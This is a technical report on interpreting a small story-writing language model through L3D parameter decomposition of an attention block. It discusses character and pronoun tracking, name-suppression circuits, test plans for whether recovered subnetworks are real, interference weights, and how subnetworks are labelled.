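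Most of these texts don't mention a second character who could follow "Lily and". For those texts, the first logit for subnetwork 71 is "Ben", probably because Ben is a common partner for Lily in the stories. In the one text where Tom has just spoken, the first logit is "Tom", and "Ben" isn't among the top five. This suggests that the subnetwork uses the context, but it is only one example, and "Tom" is already the second logit for the other texts that end in "Lily and". Replacing "Tom" with a name that rarely appears alongside Lily, such as "Otto", would show whether the subnetwork promotes whichever name the text contains.

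Subnetwork 42 helps choose the subject after an opening phrase. When the text is only "One day,", its first logits are "she" and "Lily". After "with his ball. One day," and "Timmy. One day,", neither appears and "Tim" comes first. After "As Timmy rode his bike,", the first logit is "he". The effect depends on earlier words, but a masculine word anywhere in the excerpt would be enough to explain it.

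#### Mothers and speakers

Subnetworks 30 and 37 seem to have more to do with mothers than with tracking a character. All five texts for 37 have "mom" as the first logit, whether they end in "her", "his" or "Lily's". Each possessive begins a clause, so "mom" would be the subject. In subnetwork 30 the possessive comes after a verb, as in "told her", and the logits are more varied, including "friend", "grandma" and "voice".

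Predicting "mom" in these texts doesn't require knowing who "her" refers to, since nearly every child in the stories has a mother. The referent would matter in a text like "Lily's mom came home. She hugged her", where "her" probably refers to the mother and "mom" would be a bad guess. If subnetwork 30 affects "mom" just as much in this text, it isn't tracking who "her" refers to.

Subnetwork 16 is a better candidate. After a quotation ends, stories usually continue with another character replying or the speaker doing something. When Sara has just spoken, the first logits are "Ben", "Tom" and "She". When Ben has just spoken, they are "He", "Lily" and "Mia". Both lists contain other characters' names and a pronoun that fits the speaker, but not the speaker's name.

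The other three texts don't name a speaker, so the evidence comes from two examples. Swapping the names would be an easy test. If Mia rather than Ben says she can go faster, the subnetwork should affect "She" and a boy's name. Knowing the signs of the changes would also help, since a speaker's name could be missing from the list only because the subnetwork has little effect on it.

#### The limit of 16 tokens

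L3D used excerpts of only 16 tokens, so it could not have shown that the model tracks characters across a story. Most excerpts start partway through a story. If the story introduced Lily in its first sentence and the excerpt begins at "to climb on.", the model does not receive the sentence that introduced her. Any weights in the attention block that carry information about characters over long distances would have little or no effect on the gradients that L3D decomposed.

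Using whole stories would fix this but make the decomposition harder, because the gradient of a 200-token story can have a much higher rank than the 25 that L3D allowed each subnetwork.

### Copying, induction and suppression

Attention heads could produce these results in several ways, the simplest being to attend to names and raise their logits. The head in Eldan and Li's model that attends to "Tom" and "Lucy" could work like this.

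However, copying alone often gives the wrong name. In the text "Lily and Ben ran home. Lily and", a head might split its attention equally between the three names. If full attention to a name would raise its logit by 6, then "Lily" gains 4, because it occurs twice, and "Ben" gains 2. With no other influences or candidates, the model would give "Lily" a probability of 88 percent and write "Lily and Lily".

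An induction circuit could predict "Ben" by copying the name that followed the earlier "Lily and". But the excerpt in which Tom speaks contains no earlier "Lily and", so induction can't explain why subnetwork 71 affects "Tom" there. Decomposing a single block could also find at most part of an induction circuit.

The other solution is to suppress a name the sentence has already used. If another head lowers the logit of "Lily" by 5 in the example, "Lily" falls to −1, with "Ben" at 2, and the probability of "Ben" rises to 95 percent. This works without an earlier "Lily and", and a similar mechanism could explain why the speaker's name is missing from the logits of subnetwork 16.

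Researchers have studied suppression mostly through a task called indirect object identification, or IOI. In "John and Mary went to the park. John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". *GPT-2's IOI behavior*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarizes a proposed explanation in which GPT-2 identifies all the names so far, removes any that occur more than once, and outputs the one that remains. Duplicate-token heads mark repeated names, subject-inhibition heads keep later heads from attending to them, and name-mover heads copy the remaining name.

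The post also questions this explanation, using sentences like "Later, John and Mary went to ___ Park. John gave a drink to". If the blank contains "Mary", both names occur twice and the rule removes both, but GPT-2 still has to predict something. So the rule may describe the usual cases correctly without being exactly what the heads compute.

### A minimal circuit with two heads

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, asked how small a model can be and still solve this task. The training sequences contain no English except names. Each consists of a start marker, two different names, one of the two names again, a second marker, and the answer. For "John Mary John", the answer is "Mary". With six names, there are 60 possible sequences (6 × 5 × 2). The models have a width of 8 and no MLPs or layer normalization.

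A one-layer model with a single head gives each of the two names a probability of about 50 percent. It has learned to choose a name from the sequence but not which of the two to choose. With two heads, the model reaches 100 percent accuracy. Each of these heads is half as wide, so the model has no more attention weights than the one-head version, and the improvement comes from having two separate attention patterns.

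One head attends about equally to the first two names. Its output points mostly along the sum of the two name embeddings. The other head attends to the repeated name and to the name that occurs only once, and its output points mostly along the difference between them. If $c$ is the embedding of the correct name and $w$ that of the wrong one, the heads together give roughly

$$(c + w) + (c - w) = 2c$$

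So the wrong name cancels out, though not exactly in practice. Adhikari notes that the second head's output also has a component along the sum.

The equation also leaves out how the second head distinguishes the names. In a one-layer model, a head's value-output product has the same effect on a name wherever it occurs. If the head gave both names exactly the same total attention, swapping their roles would not change its output, so it must attend to them unequally. On average, about half of its attention goes to the repeated name and slightly less than half to the first two names combined. The gap may be fairly small, in which case the model's weights must amplify it.

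The model also relies on position, since a version trained without position embeddings reaches only about 70 percent accuracy. A model with two layers and one head per layer does about as well as the two-head model but works differently. Its first head collects information at the repeated name, and its second head uses that information. When Adhikari removed the first layer's output from the second head's queries, accuracy fell by about 100 percent. Removing it from the values lowered accuracy by 93 percent, and removing it from the keys lowered it by 27 percent.

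These results show that a very simple circuit can choose the other name, but the task is much easier than the same choice in a story. The repeated name is always in the same place, and every training batch contained all 60 possible sequences, so the model could not be tested on new ones. Adhikari argues that circuits in large models may be more complicated because they have to learn many tasks at once. That probably applies to even a small story model.

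### Tracking in other models

No one appears to have published a complete circuit for tracking characters in an ordinary story model, although sparsely trained story models contain neurons that respond to a character's state, such as hunger. The closest evidence comes from other language models.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* traces a pronoun back to a noun in "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. This requires predicting a possessive pronoun, carrying "princess" forward from the previous token and associating princesses with feminine pronouns. The researchers narrowed the computation down to 150 small pieces of the model's weights. The two strongest contributions to "her" came along different paths. With only these 150 pieces active, the probability rose to 1.000. But it fell to 0.443 when the researchers searched for the most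 damaging way to set the masks, so the 150 pieces don't include everything relevant. Because even one short sentence involves this many pieces, a single L3D subnetwork is unlikely to contain a whole pronoun computation.

*Beyond Components* (2025) identified directions in the model's weight matrices that are associated with gender. The researchers replaced the activity along these directions with its average for the opposite gender. When they amplified the change, the model almost always switched from "he" to "she" or the reverse, although the text stayed the same. This is strong evidence that the directions affect the choice of pronoun. A similar test on subnetwork 55 would show whether it can turn "He" into "She" after "Tim", though changing a pronoun's gender isn't the same as changing which character it refers to.

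*Noa Nabeshima's Shortform* suggests that a model could track several characters with pointers such as "first entity" instead of their names. If Tim is the first character and has a hammer, the model could mark "hammer" as belonging to the first entity. Later, at "Tim's", a single head could attend to objects with that mark and copy "hammer". This would be more efficient than moving the full identity of both Tim and the hammer through the network. The mechanism is a proposal, not a measured circuit, but it could be tested by swapping the order in which two characters appear.

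*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* reports a related mechanism in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model almost nine thousand times as large as the story model. The researchers wrote simple stories in which two characters each change the state of an object and may or may not see what the other does, then asked the model what each character believes. The model appears to answer by using an address to look back to an earlier token and retrieve the information it needs.

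Tracking of this kind doesn't require such a large model. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) compares language models with 48 people on natural-sounding narratives. Models reached the human level at 410 million parameters. The people did worse as the narratives became more complex, but not as they became longer. A similar comparison would be useful for story models, because making a story longer wouldn't necessarily make it harder to follow.

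Small models may use the same methods as larger ones. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that the algorithms behind several tasks, and the types of heads that carry them out, tend to recur in models of different sizes. Heads that copy and suppress names would therefore be a sensible place to start in the 8-million-parameter model. The search would have to cover all eight attention blocks, since the heads that mark a repeated name are probably in different layers from those that copy the other name.

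## Testing whether a recovered subnetwork is real

The labels suggested so far for L3D's subnetworks are each based on five texts and a few logits. That is enough for a guess, but anyone who searches 100 such short lists for grammatical patterns will probably find some that fit by chance.

A recovered subnetwork is more likely to be a real part of the model, rather than a chance pattern, if it passes four tests. The decomposition should reconstruct the gradients it started from. Changing the weights along the subnetwork should change the behavior its label describes and leave other behavior alone. The subnetwork should also reappear when the decomposition is repeated with another random seed or other settings. For the story model, Chrisman and colleagues report only the reconstruction error, which is 40 percent. Their evidence on interventions comes from toy models, which are tiny networks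 that learn a task with a known solution.

### Toy models with known circuits

The simplest toy model compresses five features into two numbers and then restores them. Chrisman and colleagues set L3D to find five rank-one subnetworks in this model, and it found one for each feature. The compressing part of each subnetwork was almost exactly parallel to the direction in which the network stores that feature. The error was still 19 percent, which the researchers attribute to interference when several features are active in the same input. They expect less interference in wider networks, which have room for many more nearly perpendicular directions.

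In that network, each weight serves only one feature. To test whether L3D can separate circuits that share weights, the researchers trained a network that computes ten weighted sums of ten inputs through a hidden layer of only five numbers. They drew the sums' coefficients at random between 0 and 3. Each circuit should carry one input's contributions to all ten outputs, so the circuits have to share the weights between the hidden layer and the outputs.

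L3D found one subnetwork per input, with an error of 6.4 percent. Chrisman and colleagues then estimated the coefficients from each subnetwork by multiplying the weights along its main path from input to output. L3D rescales every subnetwork to length 1, so this method can recover an input's coefficients only up to a common factor. A straight line relating the estimates to the true coefficients accounts for 92 percent of the variance (r² = 0.92). This is good evidence that a subnetwork can contain the right coefficients as well as become active on the right inputs.

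A variation on this network has 30 inputs in six groups of five, and the inputs in a group are active or inactive together. L3D found one subnetwork for each group, as the researchers intended. This also means L3D can't be expected to separate two computations that always occur in the same texts. Each group's circuit should have rank five, yet rank-one subnetworks reconstructed the gradients almost as well as rank-five ones. So a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a subnetwork contains the circuit's full structure.

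The hardest toy model squares each of five inputs, using four hidden layers of ten neurons. With five rank-two subnetworks, L3D again found one per input, but the error was 32 percent. The researchers attribute much of this error to their settings. They kept 10 percent of the coefficients, which with five subnetworks averages one coefficient for every two samples, and this means many gradients can't be reconstructed at all.

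L3D found the expected circuits in toy models at errors of 6, 19 and 32 percent, so an error of 40 percent in the story model doesn't rule out real subnetworks. However, Chrisman and colleagues knew how many circuits to expect in the toy models, and nobody knows this number for an attention block.

### Moving the weights along a subnetwork

The researchers moved a toy model's weights a distance $\delta$ along one subnetwork and compared the outputs for 1,000 inputs before and after. In the compressing network, this mainly changed the output for the matching feature. Outputs for inputs with other features changed a little if those features' stored directions overlapped with the matching feature's direction. Moving the weights far enough switched the computation off completely.

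The squaring network is a better test because its outputs don't depend on the weights in a simple way. Each subnetwork again mostly affected its own output. When the researchers moved the weights far along one subnetwork, other outputs began to change too, but much less than the intended one. Moving the weights along two subnetworks at once changed the two outputs more or less independently.

Chrisman and colleagues report no such intervention on the story model. Its top logits are gradients at $\delta = 0$, so they describe only the initial effect of changing the weights. We can't tell from them whether moving the weights along subnetwork 59 would ever stop the model from writing "you" after "Thank", or what else the model would get wrong by then. The researchers also suggest fine-tuning a model only along chosen subnetworks and comparing the result with steering, but they didn't try this.

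### How a local gradient can mislead

Gradients can miss important parts of a model. Suppose an attention head chooses between two tokens and scores "Anna" 6 higher than the other (these numbers are invented). The softmax gives "Anna" 0.998 of the attention. Here that share changes by only 0.0025 per unit of score, so a gradient-based estimate is that lowering the score by 8 would leave the share at about 0.98, when it would actually fall to 0.12. The more firmly a head attends to one token, the smaller the gradients of its query and key matrices become, so L3D could overlook the attention patterns that the model relies on most.

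A gradient can also have the wrong sign for a large change. A subnetwork changes the query and key matrices together. If $\Delta_Q$ and $\Delta_K$ are its parts for these two matrices, the attention score after a displacement $\delta$ is

$$x_i^T (W_Q + \delta \Delta_Q)^T (W_K + \delta \Delta_K)\, x_j = s + b\,\delta + c\,\delta^2$$

Here $s$ is the original score, $b = x_i^T(\Delta_Q^T W_K + W_Q^T \Delta_K)x_j$, and $c = x_i^T \Delta_Q^T \Delta_K x_j$. The formula is exact for a single block, because the earlier layers, and therefore $x_i$ and $x_j$, don't change. The gradient at $\delta = 0$ includes $b$ but not $c$. With invented values of $s = 2$, $b = 0.5$ and $c = -0.25$, a displacement of 0.1 raises the score to about 2.05. A displacement of 4 lowers it to 0, whereas extrapolating from the gradient gives 4.

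Chrisman and colleagues acknowledge that some directions may behave like this. They mainly reply that local attribution works reasonably well in practice, both in their toy models and in the research they cite on attribution patching and steering. They also hope that pairing each text with random reference outputs will average out the effects of curvature.

The second argument is weak. By the chain rule, the gradient for a text is

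$$g_i = J_i^T\, \nabla_y D(y, y_r)$$

where $y$ is the model's output for the text, $y_r$ is the reference output, and $J_i$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights around $W_0$. A new reference output changes only the second factor. However many references L3D averages over, it learns nothing about how the model behaves further away from $W_0$.

The argument from practice is stronger, especially because the squaring network held up under fairly large displacements. But that network has no attention, so it lacks the softmax and the query-key weight products that cause problems here.

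Methods that trace circuits through activations have the same problem with gradients close to zero. One method in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) averages the gradient over five points between two versions of an input. L3D could similarly average its gradients over several points in weight space, but this would take several times the compute.

### A test plan for subnetwork 11

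Subnetwork 11 is a good candidate for a full test because its top texts suggest a clear label. The first logit is always for the pronoun that opened the last sentence, so the label could be "continues with the same subject". Nobody has published the following test, and all its results are invented.

#### Pairs that differ in the subject

The test needs pairs of texts that differ only in who the earlier subject is. For each of three kinds of pair, the table shows which of three explanations predict that the subnetwork will respond differently to the two texts.

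| Pair | It follows the subject | It repeats the last opening pronoun | It reacts to any gendered word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anna was tired and went home." / "Tom was tired and went home." | yes | no | yes |
| "She was tired and went home." / "He was tired and went home." | yes | yes | yes |
| "Anna hugged Tom and went home." / "Tom hugged Anna and went home." | yes | no | no |

A rule that follows the first name in the text would also pass all three, so some pairs should begin with another character, as in "Tom was asleep. Anna was tired and went home."

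*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* provides a scoring method to follow. In 70 examples such as "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't", the researchers compared the logits of "he" and "she", then replaced the name with one of the other gender. They generally prefer logit differences to probability differences because logit differences may better reveal parts of the model that work against the right answer.

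For subnetwork 11, let $m(x, \delta)$ be the logit of "She" minus the logit of "He" after text $x$, with the weights moved by $\delta$ along the subnetwork. For $n$ pairs, with a female subject in $a_p$ and a male one in $b_p$, the average gap and its change are

$$G(\delta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\big[m(a_p, \delta) - m(b_p, \delta)\big], \qquad T(\delta) = G(\delta) - G(0)$$

Suppose $m$ is 3 for the texts about Anna and −3 for those about Tom, a gap of 6. If a displacement of −4 changes these values to 1 and −1, the gap falls to 2 and $T$ is −4, so the displacement has weakened the link between subject and pronoun. If the values become 5 and −1 instead, "She" has gained 2 in both texts. The gap is still 6 and $T$ is 0, so the subnetwork only favors one pronoun.

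It would also be wise to report the two values of $m$ separately. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes six pieces of a model's weights that are enough to predict "his" after "The prince lost". With only these six pieces, the model still predicted "his" when given the text about the princess. This suggests that the model defaults to the male pronoun unless something contradicts it. If the story model has a default too, a subnetwork might affect only one text in each pair.

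#### How far to move the weights

Success at a very small displacement would mean little, because L3D chose its subnetworks to match gradients in the first place. The displacement should therefore start small and double at each step, in both directions. At each step, one can check how well the gradient predicted the change:

$$R(\delta) = \frac{T(\delta)}{\delta\, G'(0)}$$

A value of $R$ near 1 means that the gradient's linear prediction is still accurate. If $G'(0)$ is 1.25, the gradient predicts a change of −5 at $\delta = -4$, so an actual change of −4 gives $R = 0.8$. A negative value would mean that the actual change had the opposite sign from the predicted one.

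The right range for $\delta$ isn't obvious. A subnetwork is a unit vector over 262,400 weights, so a displacement of 1 changes a typical weight by only about 0.002. The sweep could stop when the model gets noticeably worse at predicting ordinary stories, because any effect beyond that point might come from a broken model. It should include $\delta = -v \cdot W_0$, which removes the weights' component along the subnetwork $v$ and is probably the closest thing L3D has to an ablation.

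#### Effects on other texts

Control texts show whether the change affects anything else. Their score can be the average divergence between the model's predictions before and after the move. Comparing it with the same average for the pairs gives

$$S(\delta) = \frac{\text{mean of } D\big(f(x, W_0)\,\|\,f(x, W_0 + \delta v)\big) \text{ over the pairs}}{\text{the same mean over the control texts}}$$

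With averages of 0.30 for the pairs and 0.02 for the controls, $S$ is 15.

The choice of controls can inflate $S$. After "Thank", the model gives "you" such a high probability that almost no small change affects the prediction, so a control set full of stock phrases would give a high $S$ for nearly any subnetwork. Predictions on the controls should be about as uncertain as those on the pairs, as in "Lily went to the". Some controls should end with a full stop but mention no character, such as "The soup was hot." If the predictions change just as much on these, the subnetwork is more involved in processing the ends of sentences than in tracking subjects.

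#### Comparison with other directions

Random directions of the same length provide a baseline. To make the comparison fair, they should also have the same rank and the same share of their length in each of the four matrices. With $N$ directions $u$, the chance of a result at least this large is roughly

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{u : |T_u(\delta)| \ge |T(\delta)|\}}{1 + N}$$

If none of 199 random directions does as well as subnetwork 11, $p$ is 0.005. But this test is very easy to pass. Only 256 dimensions of the block's weight space can affect a single prediction to first order, and an unrestricted random direction has about 3 percent of its length in them, so almost any direction that comes from a gradient would do better.

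The other 99 subnetworks are a harder baseline because they all come from gradients on stories. If 12 of them change the gap at least as much as subnetwork 11 does, $p$ is 0.13, and the test does not distinguish subnetwork 11 from the rest. Subnetworks 24 and 55 would be especially interesting to compare with it because they also affect pronouns after a full stop.

#### A second decomposition

Finally, one would run L3D again with the same settings but a new random seed and another 10,000 excerpts. If the new subnetworks are $v'_1$ to $v'_{100}$, two scores are useful:

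$$M = \max_j |v_{11} \cdot v'_j|, \qquad C = \lVert B^T v_{11} \rVert^2$$

$M$ measures how closely the best match in the new run points along the same line as subnetwork 11. The columns of $B$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the 100 new subnetworks, so $C$ is the share of subnetwork 11's squared length that lies in that space.

The second score matters because individual subnetworks can change between seeds even when the space they span stays roughly the same. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports this pattern in sparse autoencoders, where many features rarely reappear with another seed but concentrate in lower-dimensional spaces that do. If subnetwork 11 had $M = 0.35$ and $C = 0.9$, L3D would similarly have found the same region of weight space but divided it differently. That could easily happen with the subnetworks for "not" after "did",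 which seem to share one function across several directions. Labeling the group would then make more sense than labeling each member.

The same study also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights as a control. L3D needs this control too, because if subnetworks from a story model with random weights were equally stable, their stability would reflect the texts and the network's layout rather than anything the model had learned.

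### Circuits that recur but aren't specific

Results from larger models suggest that a subnetwork can pass some of these tests easily and fail others. Li and Subramani looked for circuits in five models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks that included addition, logic, science questions and indirect object identification. They searched once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units, and once with individual MLP neurons. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10 percent of units with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit, $S$, contains every unit selected for at least half of the examples.

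If $C_i$ is the set of units selected for example $i$, consistency is the average share of that set that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

To test specificity, they set a circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy from removing its own circuit, minus the average drop from removing the circuits of the other five tasks. They repeated everything with two attribution methods. One averages gradients between two inputs, and the other, called relevance patching, changes the rules of the backward pass.

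| | Heads and MLP blocks | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, averaged gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, relevance patching | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, averaged gradients | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, relevance patching | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks recur from example to example, but removing another task's circuit does almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Circuits made of neurons are specific to their task, but very few of the neurons recur from example to example. Li and Subramani also tried sparse autoencoder features in one model and got results close to those for neurons.

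Many of the large circuits would have passed an ordinary ablation test. For most tasks, removing the circuit hurt accuracy more than removing a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. That comparison can't reveal that removing the circuit hurts other tasks just as much. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks had 17 units in common, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were heads. One of those heads attends mostly to the start of the text, whatever the task.

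The choice of method also had a large effect. For heads and MLP blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, on a scale from 0 (no shared units) to 1 (identical circuits). Circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56, when both were found with the method that averages gradients. The main contrast between large units and neurons doesn't seem to depend on how the researchers removed the units, since replacing activations with averages gave very similar results.

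Subnetwork 76, which is active on 41 percent of excerpts, probably resembles the shared MLP blocks, while L3D's narrower subnetworks may be closer to neurons. One could measure the consistency of subnetwork 11 by taking texts with a clear subject and counting how often L3D selects it. If L3D selected it on only 10 percent of them, the label "continues with the same subject" would be too broad, even if the subnetwork had a strong effect on that 10 percent.

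A test of sufficiency can also mislead, because the rest of the network may override a subnetwork that produces the right output on its own. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes six pieces of a model that, in isolation, gave "her" a probability of 0.895 after "The princess lost", higher than in the full model. Partly restoring the other pieces in the most damaging combination reduced that probability to below 0.0005.

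### Interference weights

A connection can also be large without doing anything useful. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with a width of 256 and 2.9 million parameters on general English text and code. They then rewrote it as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and output logits, which they call virtual weights. For example, the virtual weight from a current token to a next token is the dot product of the current token's embedding with the vector that produces the next token's logit.

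The model represents each of its 4,096 tokens with only 256 numbers, so strengthening one of these connections also changes others. Turner and colleagues use the term "interference weights" for connections that have no real effect or make the predictions worse. Their main example is the token "IN", which comes before the final "E" in "ACETYLCHOLINE". Its largest direct connection is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

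They measure a connection in two ways. Its helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss (how badly it predicts the actual next token) when they remove the connection. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much the removal changes the predictions, for better or worse. For a connection of size $w$ to the logit of token $j$, this is

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big]$$

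where $s$ is the activation at the start of the connection, $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the text. With invented numbers and $s = 1$, a connection of size 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.0000045. A connection of size 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 has 0.105, over 20,000 times as much.

Ranking the connections of "IN" by effectiveness puts "utions" about three orders of magnitude below the top and moves "E" up to second place. Across the whole model, removing the least effective 70 percent of connections raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. The full model's loss on new text was 3.38. The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, while those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful.

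The list of meaningful connections is still long, however. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, nearly half (47.6 percent) were helpful on average. In the full model that would be over 150 million connections, far more than the 2.9 million parameters it started with. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better set of units would help more than a better way of ranking connections. The model's loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some of the harmful connections.

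They expect similar interference between the parts that parameter decompositions find. L3D's logit lists already contain something that looks like it. "Ptions" after "Thank" resembles "utions" after "IN", since both are large raw effects on a token that the model would never write. If $a_j$ is the rate at which a subnetwork changes the logit of token $j$, the divergence for a small displacement is approximately

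$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^2 \sum_j p_j (a_j - \bar a)^2, \qquad \bar a = \sum_j p_j a_j$$

Ranking each token by its term in this sum, instead of by the absolute value of $a_j$, would add the missing weighting by probability to the lists.

A subnetwork that affects pronouns might make the model's pronoun predictions worse, because L3D treats mistakes and correct predictions alike. One could test this for subnetwork 11 by setting $\delta = -v \cdot W_0$ and measuring the loss on real story sentences that begin with "He", "She" or "They". If the loss rises, the weights along $v$ were helping the model choose the right pronoun.

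## Labelling what each subnetwork does

Causal tests need a label to check, such as "continues with the same subject". For L3D, a person writes that label from two lists, the top texts and the top logits. Chrisman and colleagues show ten subnetworks that they call cherry-picked in their main results and put the full set in an appendix. They conclude that most subnetworks in the full set correspond to a computation a person can interpret, but they leave the annotation to the reader and give no rule for deciding which ones do.

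### A tally of the first twenty

One possible rule gives each label two parts, the kind of place where a text stops and the kind of token that comes next. A sample fits the label if its text stops at that kind of place and at least one of its five logits is for that kind of token. A subnetwork passes if at least four of its five samples fit a single label that contains no "either this or that". The tally below, for subnetworks 0 to 19, is this report's own.

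| Subnetwork | Best label (where the text stops → what comes next) | Samples that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "From that" → "day" | 5 |
| 1 | none | 1 |
| 2 | end of a sentence → the marker that ends a story | 5 |
| 3 | "named" → a name | 3 |
| 4 | possible end of a sentence → punctuation | 4 |
| 5 | "Once upon" → "a" | 5 |
| 6 | "had so" → "much" | 2 |
| 7 | adjective for a feeling → full stop | 4 |
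| 8 | form of "do" → "not" | 5 |
| 9 | verb without its ending → the ending | 3 |
| 10 | "that day on" → punctuation | 3 |
| 11 | end of a sentence → the pronoun that opened it | 5 |
| 12 | opening quotation mark → first word of the speech | 3 |
| 13 | end of a sentence → first word of the next | 4 |
| 14 | unfinished noun phrase → noun | 3 |
| 15 | unfinished word → its ending | 4 |
| 16 | closing quotation mark → next subject | 5 |
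| 17 | "have" → "to" | 2 |
| 18 | "shook his" or "shaking his" → "head" | 3 |
| 19 | form of "do" → "not" | 4 |

Eleven of the twenty pass, so "most" is barely true. If all five samples had to fit, six would pass, and if three were enough, seventeen would. The paper's claim therefore depends heavily on how many exceptions are allowed. Twenty is also a small sample. Even if it were random, the share of all 100 subnetworks that pass could be anywhere from about 35 to 75 percent. Another annotator would probably decide some cases differently, such as subnetwork 4, whose label is very broad.

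Nine of the ten chosen examples pass, a higher rate than in the full set. Subnetwork 18 fails because it mixes "shook his head" with "look at each other". Anyone who reads only the main results will therefore overestimate how well the full set does.

### Subnetworks that are active on many texts

The subnetworks that pass tend to be active on fewer excerpts. Their median activation fraction is 0.067, compared with 0.114 for the nine that fail. The difference is much clearer at the extremes of the full table. The ten subnetworks with the lowest activation fractions (0.008 to 0.035) all pass. Of the ten with the highest (0.192 to 0.411), only subnetworks 40, 65 and 76 pass.

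Subnetwork 48, with an activation fraction of 0.357, is a typical failure. Its texts include "with its beak and brings", "They go to the" and "She ran", and their first logits are "him", "park" and "around". All three texts involve movement, but that would be hard to turn into a prediction about other texts.

Subnetwork 76 is active on even more excerpts (0.411), yet it passes. All five of its texts stop where a sentence could end, as in "They like to play in the park", and all five lists include "and". But four of the texts are also about playing, so the label "sentences about playing" would fit them almost as well. The two labels lead to very different predictions for a sentence such as "The soup was hot", and we can't tell from the five samples which label is right.

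Subnetwork 65 is the clearest exception to the pattern. It has an activation fraction of 0.243, but all five of its texts stop at a form of "do", and the top logit is always "not". This label can hardly account for all of its activity, because each story would need about three separate uses of "do", "does" or "did" to put one in 24 percent of 16-token excerpts. (The tokenizer treats "didn" as a different token.) The subnetwork is probably also active on many texts unrelated to negation.

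### What the top logits leave out

The logit lists use absolute values, so they don't show whether a step along a subnetwork makes "you" more or less likely after "Thank". Each subnetwork's overall sign is arbitrary, so printing the signs would only help compare tokens within a subnetwork. If two tokens have opposite signs, a step in either direction raises the logit of one and lowers the logit of the other.

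A more misleading problem is that the expected word is sometimes missing altogether:

| Subnetwork | Activation fraction | Where the five top texts stop | Expected next token | Logits listed instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.018 | "One" | day | of, was, night, sunny |
| 36 | 0.091 | "The end" | full stop | exclamation mark, of, was, result |
| 45 | 0.035 | "there was" | a | an, the, one, two, something |
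| 29 | 0.030 | "care" (two), "a lot", "made", "a big bag" | of | for, to, from, with, in |

Someone who took these lists at face value might label subnetwork 70 "completes 'One of'". But the listed tokens are rivals of "day", and a change that affects only the rivals still changes the probability of "day". Suppose the model gives "day" a probability of 0.9 and "of" and "was" 0.05 each. If a small step along the subnetwork changes the logit of token $j$ at a rate $a_j$, its probability changes at the rate

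$$\frac{dp_j}{d\delta} = p_j\,(a_j - \bar a), \qquad \bar a = \sum_k p_k a_k$$

Suppose the logit gradient is 1 for "of" and "was" and 0 for "day". Then $\bar a$ is 0.1, and the probabilities of "of" and "was" each rise at a rate of 0.045, while that of "day" falls at 0.09. The probability of "day" changes most, but "day" would not appear on the list because its logit gradient is zero. A better label for subnetwork 70 might be "how certain the model is of 'day' after 'One'".

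Some of these lists may contain more than rivals. After "there was", the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word, so subnetwork 45 could be part of a real grammatical decision. Ranking tokens by the signed change in their probability would at least show whether "a" loses the probability that "an" gains.

For attention blocks, L3D's lists also leave out which earlier token the block used, since each text shows only where the model makes the affected prediction. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) describes a labelling method that gives a language model the patterns at both the destination and the source. The method finds these pairs of positions by searching 32-token chunks from 10,000 texts for places where a signal contributes strongly to a head's attention score. For subnetwork 71, such evidence could show whether the block attends to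 an earlier "Tom" when it affects the prediction of "Tom" after "Lily and".

### Automated labels

A person can read 100 short lists in an afternoon, but larger decompositions have thousands of parts, so researchers have language models write the labels. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), Bills and colleagues first automated labelling in 2023 for individual neurons in GPT-2, and others later applied it to the directions that sparse autoencoders find. Labelling attention heads can take more steps. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) describes a method that starts with a neuron that predicts a particular token, finds prompts that activate it strongly, works out which heads caused the activation, and then generates explanations for those heads.

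*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes automated labelling of the rank-one components of a 67-million-parameter model. For each component, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview received up to 30 texts on which the component was active, with 20 tokens of context on either side. It also received the component's layer, how often the component was active, and tables of the tokens that typically appeared at the active position or that the 67-million-parameter model predicted there. Gemini had to return an eight-word label with a short explanation. The labels cover the 10,000 components that were active most often, since the others were active too rarely to give reliable evidence.

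Choosing texts as this procedure did would improve L3D's lists. The labeller saw a random sample of the texts on which the component was active, rather than the five on which it was most active. The sample therefore showed typical activity, which the top texts for subnetworks 65 and 76 may not represent.

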